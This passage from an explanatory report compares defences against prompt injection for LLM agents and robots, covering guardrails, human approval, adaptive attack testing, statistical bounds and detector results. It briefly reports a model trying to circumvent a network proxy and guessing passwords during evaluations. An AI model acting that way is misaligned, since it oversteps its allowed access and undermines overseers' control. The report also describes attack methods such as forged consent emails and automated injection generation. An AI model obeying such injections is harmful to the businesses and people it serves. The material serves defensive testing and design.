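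*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes RoboGuard as a safeguard that uses one call to a language model to turn general safety rules into logical conditions for the robot's current surroundings. Ordinary software then checks the robot's plan against those conditions before the robot moves.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) reports tests of RoboGuard, a safety guardrail, on a Jackal robot. In one test, the attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard had no conditions to enforce at first because the robot's map was empty. Once the robot had detected a person and added them to the map, RoboGuard created a condition that kept the robot away from them. RoboGuard stopped all the attacks in the physical tests without reducing the robot's ability to do legitimate work.

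RoboGuard had done less well in simulation, where the researchers could create harder situations, so the perfect result may partly reflect easier tests. It also can't protect a person the sensors don't detect. *PROTEA* (2026), a paper on securing robots' plans, cites an earlier finding that other defences often miss attacks or raise many false alarms.

A robot may also have no time to ask for approval. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that a robot's safety checks must meet strict time limits and that small errors can grow from one movement to the next. A speed limit or an emergency stop outside the model serves the same purpose as a payment cap.

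### Human approval and withheld authority

There is usually time to ask a person about a payment, but that person has to find the few attacks among many harmless requests. Jia and colleagues also tested LlamaFirewall, a safeguard from Meta that can refer a step to a human reviewer. It referred 158 of 311 steps in attacked tasks and 80 of 416 steps in legitimate ones.

The test had no human reviewers, so the researchers calculated results for two extremes. If the system treated each referral as advice, 40.2% of attacks succeeded and the agent approved 50.5% of legitimate requests. If it blocked every referred step, those figures fell to 5.6% and 26.2%. With a perfect reviewer, 5.6% of attacks would succeed and the agent would approve 50.5% of legitimate requests. If the reviewer approved every referral, 40.2% of attacks would still succeed.

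This habit is hard to avoid because attacks are so rare. If the retailer makes 20,000 payments a year and attackers target 20 of them, the reviewer would, at these rates, receive about 15,000 harmless steps and 30 steps from attacks. Only one referral in 500 would be worth stopping. At a minute each, the reviews would take about 250 hours a year.

The retailer should therefore require approval only for a few actions, such as large payments and changes to bank details. The approval screen should take its information from the retailer's own records, because the agent's summary may repeat the attacker's claims. The approval must come through a channel that outsiders can't write to. In one DTaP attack, the attacker emailed a forged conversation in which the user seemed to agree to a $2,500 payment, so that the agent would take it as consent.

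The retailer could also give the agent no bank credentials. The agent would read invoices and prepare payments, and an employee would enter each one. This is safer than an approval button, because an agent that holds the credentials may find a way around the button. If entering a payment takes two minutes, 20,000 payments a year would take about 670 hours, or $20,000 at $30 an hour. The employee could still copy a wrong account number from the agent's draft, so they should take the number from the supplier list.

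### A payments clerk's agent

In the first version of the payments agent, a clerk asks it to prepare and send payments for orders other staff have approved. It reads only the retailer's own records, so the main risks are a dishonest clerk, a stolen login and the model's mistakes. Hardening such as SecPO would add little, because it assumes an honest user.

The DTaP results can illustrate the choice of model, although the two models ran in different frameworks. If an agent handles 20,000 tasks a year and each failure costs $50, using Opus 4.6 in Claude Code instead of GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's framework would add 120 failures, or $6,000, a year. It would also reduce the number of successful direct attacks by 47.5 per 100 attempts. With one attempt every two years, choosing Opus would save money overall if a successful attack costs more than about $25,000.

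An attacker who could empty the account would take far more than that. But suppose the bank limits payments to $50,000 a day, and a second employee must release any payment that doesn't match an approved order. If these controls stop 90% of the attacks the model obeys, the threshold rises to about $250,000, well above the daily limit. The retailer can then keep whichever model does the work best. The gap in legitimate tasks was only about one in 200, so it may be due to chance. If the retailer's own trial finds no gap, it should take the more resistant model, provided it costs no more to run.

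The agent should not be able to edit bank details. A dishonest clerk would then need a colleague's help to redirect a payment, and the model couldn't add a new recipient by mistake.

### An agent that reads invoices and pays them

The second version reads invoices from the retailer's mailbox and pays them, so strangers can now write to an agent that moves money. If one invoice in 1,000 contains an attack, the agent receives 20 attacks a year. At the DTaP rates for indirect attacks, GPT-5.2 would follow about eight of them a year and Opus 4.6 about one every eight years. The more resistant model now saves money overall if a successful attack costs more than about $750, and many invoices are for more than that.

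The retailer still shouldn't rely on the model alone, because one successful attack every eight years could empty the account. The payment software should pay only accounts on the supplier list and only amounts that match an order and a delivery. When a supplier reports new bank details, an employee should call the number already on file, not the one in the email. The daily limit caps the loss from any attack that gets past these checks.

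The hardest case is an attacker who has taken over a supplier's mailbox and sends a false invoice for a real delivery. Only the account number is wrong, so the model has little reason to be suspicious, and an employee who reads the same email may not notice either. Checking the account number against the supplier list still exposes the fraud, because the attacker can't change the list by email.

Both a resistant model and firm limits are worth having for this agent. If the retailer can't keep the supplier list separate, or can't afford to lose the amount of a single ordinary invoice, it should let the agent read invoices and prepare payments but have a person make them.

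### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems in uses that the Act classifies as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. They must also resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model fail.

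Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't specify whether the protection should be inside or outside the model. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, stop it and remain aware that they may tend to trust its output too much. An approval button would be weak evidence of such oversight if staff clicked it without reading what they were approving.

The Act classifies some financial AI systems as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. Yang and colleagues write more broadly that it classifies financial AI systems as high-risk, but an agent that only pays a retailer's suppliers is not on the list. AI in medical devices and some machinery can be high-risk under separate product rules.

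Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. A company that adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use can become the provider. Other companies that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs.

The EU has postponed these duties through a change that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. If the retailer built an agent to decide which customers may buy on credit, the agent would have to meet Article 15 from 2 December 2027.

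## Testing the choice before launch and after each change

Published attack rates come from other organisations' tasks, frameworks and safeguards, so the retailer has to measure its own system before relying on those rates. It needs a test copy with invented customers, a dummy payment account and no working passwords. Network limits set outside the agent should block the copy from reaching live systems, because the agent may ignore an instruction to stay inside the test. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 tried several times to get around a network proxy during evaluations. An early version that was accidentally logged out of a service tried guessing common passwords.

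### Four runs, in order

The retailer should start by testing ordinary work, without attacks. Staff write down the right outcome for each of a few hundred past complaints, and the retailer then tests every arrangement under consideration on those same complaints. For each failure, it records whether the safeguard blocked a legitimate action, the model refused, the agent stopped to ask for confirmation, or the agent got the task wrong. Only the first two count as false blocks, but all four reduce utility.

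A few hundred tasks give a rough estimate of the failure rate. If 30 out of 300 fail, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 14%. Comparing two arrangements is more precise, because the retailer can look at just the complaints that one completed and the other didn't.

The retailer next tests static attacks, hiding them in copies of the same complaints so that each attacked case has a clean version to compare it with. *AgentSecBench* (2026) pairs its cases in this way and gives every defence the same task and attack, since a comparison is unfair if one defence faced a stronger attack. As in Han's experiment, the retailer records whether each attack succeeded and, if not, whether the model refused it, stopped partway or was blocked by the framework.

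The test should also record whether the agent still dealt with the complaint. In *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o with a filter called PromptGuard2 completed 60.0% of tasks when there was no attack and 20.8% when there was. When the filter detects an injection, it discards the tool's whole output. The agent often needed the rest of that output, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the work would have succeeded.

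The third run uses adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static and adaptive attacks on each of several defences for a small Qwen model. On average, the static attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the adaptive ones 41.8%. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against the defences that did best against static attacks, including PIGuard and Meta-SecAlign.

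A retailer could afford to copy the method in *AutoDojo*. A language model reads a ranked list of the injections tried so far, suggests why each worked or failed, and writes a new one. The test system tries the new injection on several user requests and returns only the number of successes. Six rounds raised the attack success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini from zero to 28.0%.

The retailer should record the attack method, the number of attempts, the model that writes the attacks, and what the attacker knows about the defence. The method matters because, with the same number of trial runs, the best of four earlier methods reached only 18.1% against PIGuard. Static attacks sometimes do better than adaptive ones against weak defences, so the retailer should use the higher of the two figures.

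Six rounds may be too few to represent a patient attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that worked was a filter in ordinary code that checked each answer before release and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The task probably suited the filter, because the secrets were planted in advance and the code could look for them, which is easier than recognising a customer's complaint.

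Finally, the retailer repeats the attacks with each layer switched off. Anthropic did this for its Chrome extension, testing models alone, with the old safeguards, and with improved ones. The retailer can test the safeguard without the model's resistance by using a model that never refuses, as Red Hat did. It can test a fixed rule without a model by sending forbidden refunds straight to the payment software.

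Without this run, testers can credit a safeguard with resistance that comes from the model. In *AutoDojo*, static attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so every defence tested on that model looked almost perfect. If even adaptive attacks succeed no more often with the safeguard off, the retailer may be accepting false blocks for little benefit. If replacing the hardened model with the original makes no difference, the same applies to the hardening.

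### How much a clean result proves

Suppose that no attack succeeds in n trials. If each attack has a probability p of succeeding, and the trials are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

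In Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Opus 5 with Auto Mode succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, but the true rate could still be about 2.3%. If the retailer's invoice-paying agent receives 20 attacks a year, that rate would mean about one success every two years, compared with one every 50 years at a rate of 0.1%.

| To support a rate below | Trials needed with no successes | Trials needed with one success |
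|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The retailer should set the number of trials beforehand. If an attack succeeds and the retailer repairs the weakness, it has to restart the count with new attacks. Otherwise it could keep repairing and retesting until the model passed, without showing much about how it handles untried attacks.

It is easy to automate 3,000 trials but much harder to make them independent. In Anthropic's browser tests, attackers had up to ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. Repeated attempts on one scenario aren't independent, so 129 is a safer count than 1,290, which would give a bound of 0.23%.

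AgentDyn has the same problem. It has 560 attack cases, but Li and colleagues made them by combining 60 user tasks with 28 attacker's goals, so each goal appears in 20 cases. A common correction estimates how many independent trials the cases are worth:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases that share a goal, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always the same. If a defence stopped all 560 attacks and ρ were 0.2, the cases would be equivalent to about 117 independent trials, and the bound would be 2.6% instead of 0.5%. If ρ were 1, they would be equivalent to only 28 trials, and the bound would be about 10%. With ρ at 0.2, supporting a claim of under 0.1% would take about 14,400 cases built from 720 different goals.

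A clean result gives no information about the correlation ρ, since every case had the same outcome. The retailer can estimate ρ from the runs with the safeguard off, where some attacks succeed, though it may differ once the safeguard is on.

Even the corrected bound applies only to attacks like the ones tested. All 560 AgentDyn cases use the same wording to present the attacker's order as important. Li and colleagues think many newer models have probably been trained on this wording, so a low rate may show only that a model recognises it. The retailer should reserve some attacks for testing only, and replace them once anyone has used them to adjust the model or the safeguard.

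### Defences in changing tasks

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn because they thought existing tests made defences look too usable. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, so a defence can do well by holding the agent to its first plan. In AgentDyn, all 60 tasks require a change of plan, and each includes a helpful instruction from an outside source, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. The tasks cover shopping, software projects and daily life, and take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo.

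The study tested ten defences. The table shows some of the results with GPT-4o, except that Meta-SecAlign used Llama-3.3-70B.

| Defence | Utility without attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main results, although it had completed 76.3% of AgentDojo's tasks in the APEX comparison. A plan written in advance can't include a step the agent discovers later. PIGuard had trouble telling helpful instructions from malicious ones. DRIFT, which starts from a plan but can approve departures from it, kept more utility.

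Meta-SecAlign had the best balance, and Li and colleagues consider this kind of training the more practical approach. Its attack success rate was still more than four times its 1.9% on AgentDojo. The unhardened Llama completed only 10.0% of the tasks, so its attack success rate of 11.9% may be low partly because it could do so little. Comparing the two models therefore doesn't show how much resistance the training added.

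These results don't rule out CaMeL for the retailer. The researchers chose every AgentDyn task to be difficult for a fixed plan and told the agents not to ask for confirmation, so a person could not approve an unplanned step. They also acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models. The retailer can count how many of its ordinary complaints require a change of plan. If one in 20 do, a fixed plan with a person to handle the exceptions could work well, but if half do, the retailer needs a different safeguard.

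### Detectors in different settings

Prompt injection filters also perform differently across settings. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several detectors on 694 prompts from three public collections, then tested them on 149 other prompts from the same collections and on three outside sets of 768, 678 and 3,986 prompts. Each outside set was half attacks and half harmless prompts. They repeated the training three times with different samples and averaged the results.

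The table gives the best detector in each setting by macro-F1, a score that reflects both missed attacks and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The last column shows results for one detector, DeBERTa, set to block 1% of harmless prompts.

| Test prompts | Best detector and its score | Attacks DeBERTa caught |
|---|---|---|
| Same collections as the training | RoBERTa, 0.95 | 74% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa, 0.75 | 34% |
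| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious wording | A simple word-frequency model, 0.81 | 35% |
| A larger general set of injections | A model of sentence meaning with added rules, 0.73 | 10% |

A retailer that tested DeBERTa only on familiar prompts would expect it to catch about three in four attacks. On the general set, it caught one in ten while still blocking 1% of harmless prompts. Even that result may be optimistic, because the researchers calculated the setting that blocks 1% of harmless prompts separately for each test set. A retailer that fixed the setting before launch could block far more or far less than 1% of its harmless mail.

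LLM Guard, a ready-made filter, scored 0.72 on the general set and 0.45 on the set of harmless prompts with suspicious wording and their matching attacks. The second set may resemble a support mailbox, where a customer might well write "please ignore my previous message". *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison of 15 filters, also found that results depended on the test set. A simple detector caught 61.8% of attacks from familiar collections and 39.6% from new ones.

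Both studies classified prompts and did not run agents, so they don't show how much harm the missed attacks would have caused. But they give the retailer a reason to test a filter on its own mail, including the messages most likely to set off a false alarm.

### Changes that reopen the choice

The retailer doesn't have to repeat every test after every change. The table lists which tests to repeat and which results should lead the retailer to change the arrangement.

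| Change | Tests to repeat | Result that would change the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All four runs | The new version obeys attacks that the safeguard misses: keep the old version or add a control. A general-purpose model now resists as well as the hardened one and does more of the work: switch to it. |
| New agent framework | All four runs, after checking message roles and labels | An attack that used to fail now succeeds: restore the missing control before moving. |
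| New source of content | Ordinary tasks and adaptive attacks that use that source | Attacks cause harm that no fixed rule catches: use a hardened model, or read the source in a separate session. |
| New tool | Ordinary tasks, forbidden calls sent directly to the tool, and adaptive attacks that aim to misuse it | A forbidden action goes through: withhold the tool or limit its permissions. |
| Wider group of users | Ordinary tasks from the new users, direct attacks, and attempts to reach other users' data | A user gets past the limits: move the limit out of the prompt and into the permissions or the payment software. |

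A new version or a change of settings can make a model easier or harder to attack. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attack success fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5, but VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in the coding test. Switching on extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, raised the browser rate for Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5% but slightly lowered it for Opus 5. The retailer should therefore test again after changing settings, as it would for a new version.

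The safeguard may also work differently with the new model. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* tested PriorityGoal, a prompt that tells the model to put safety first. With this prompt, the share of unsafe questions answered fell from 18.1% to 7.5% for a DeepSeek model but rose from 7.5% to 25.6% for a Llama model.

New tools can reduce utility even if nobody misuses them. Progent, which adjusts the agent's access to tools as it works, reduced utility by at most seven points in *AutoDojo*'s tests on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, it cut GPT-4o's utility from 53.3% to 6.7%. Li and colleagues attribute much of the loss to Progent's mistakes about access, which built up over long tasks with more tools (about 33 per task instead of 20).

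New users may write vaguer requests than the trained support staff, which would make attacks more likely to succeed. The retailer could try giving them a form with fixed choices, such as "refund" or "replacement", before paying for a different model.
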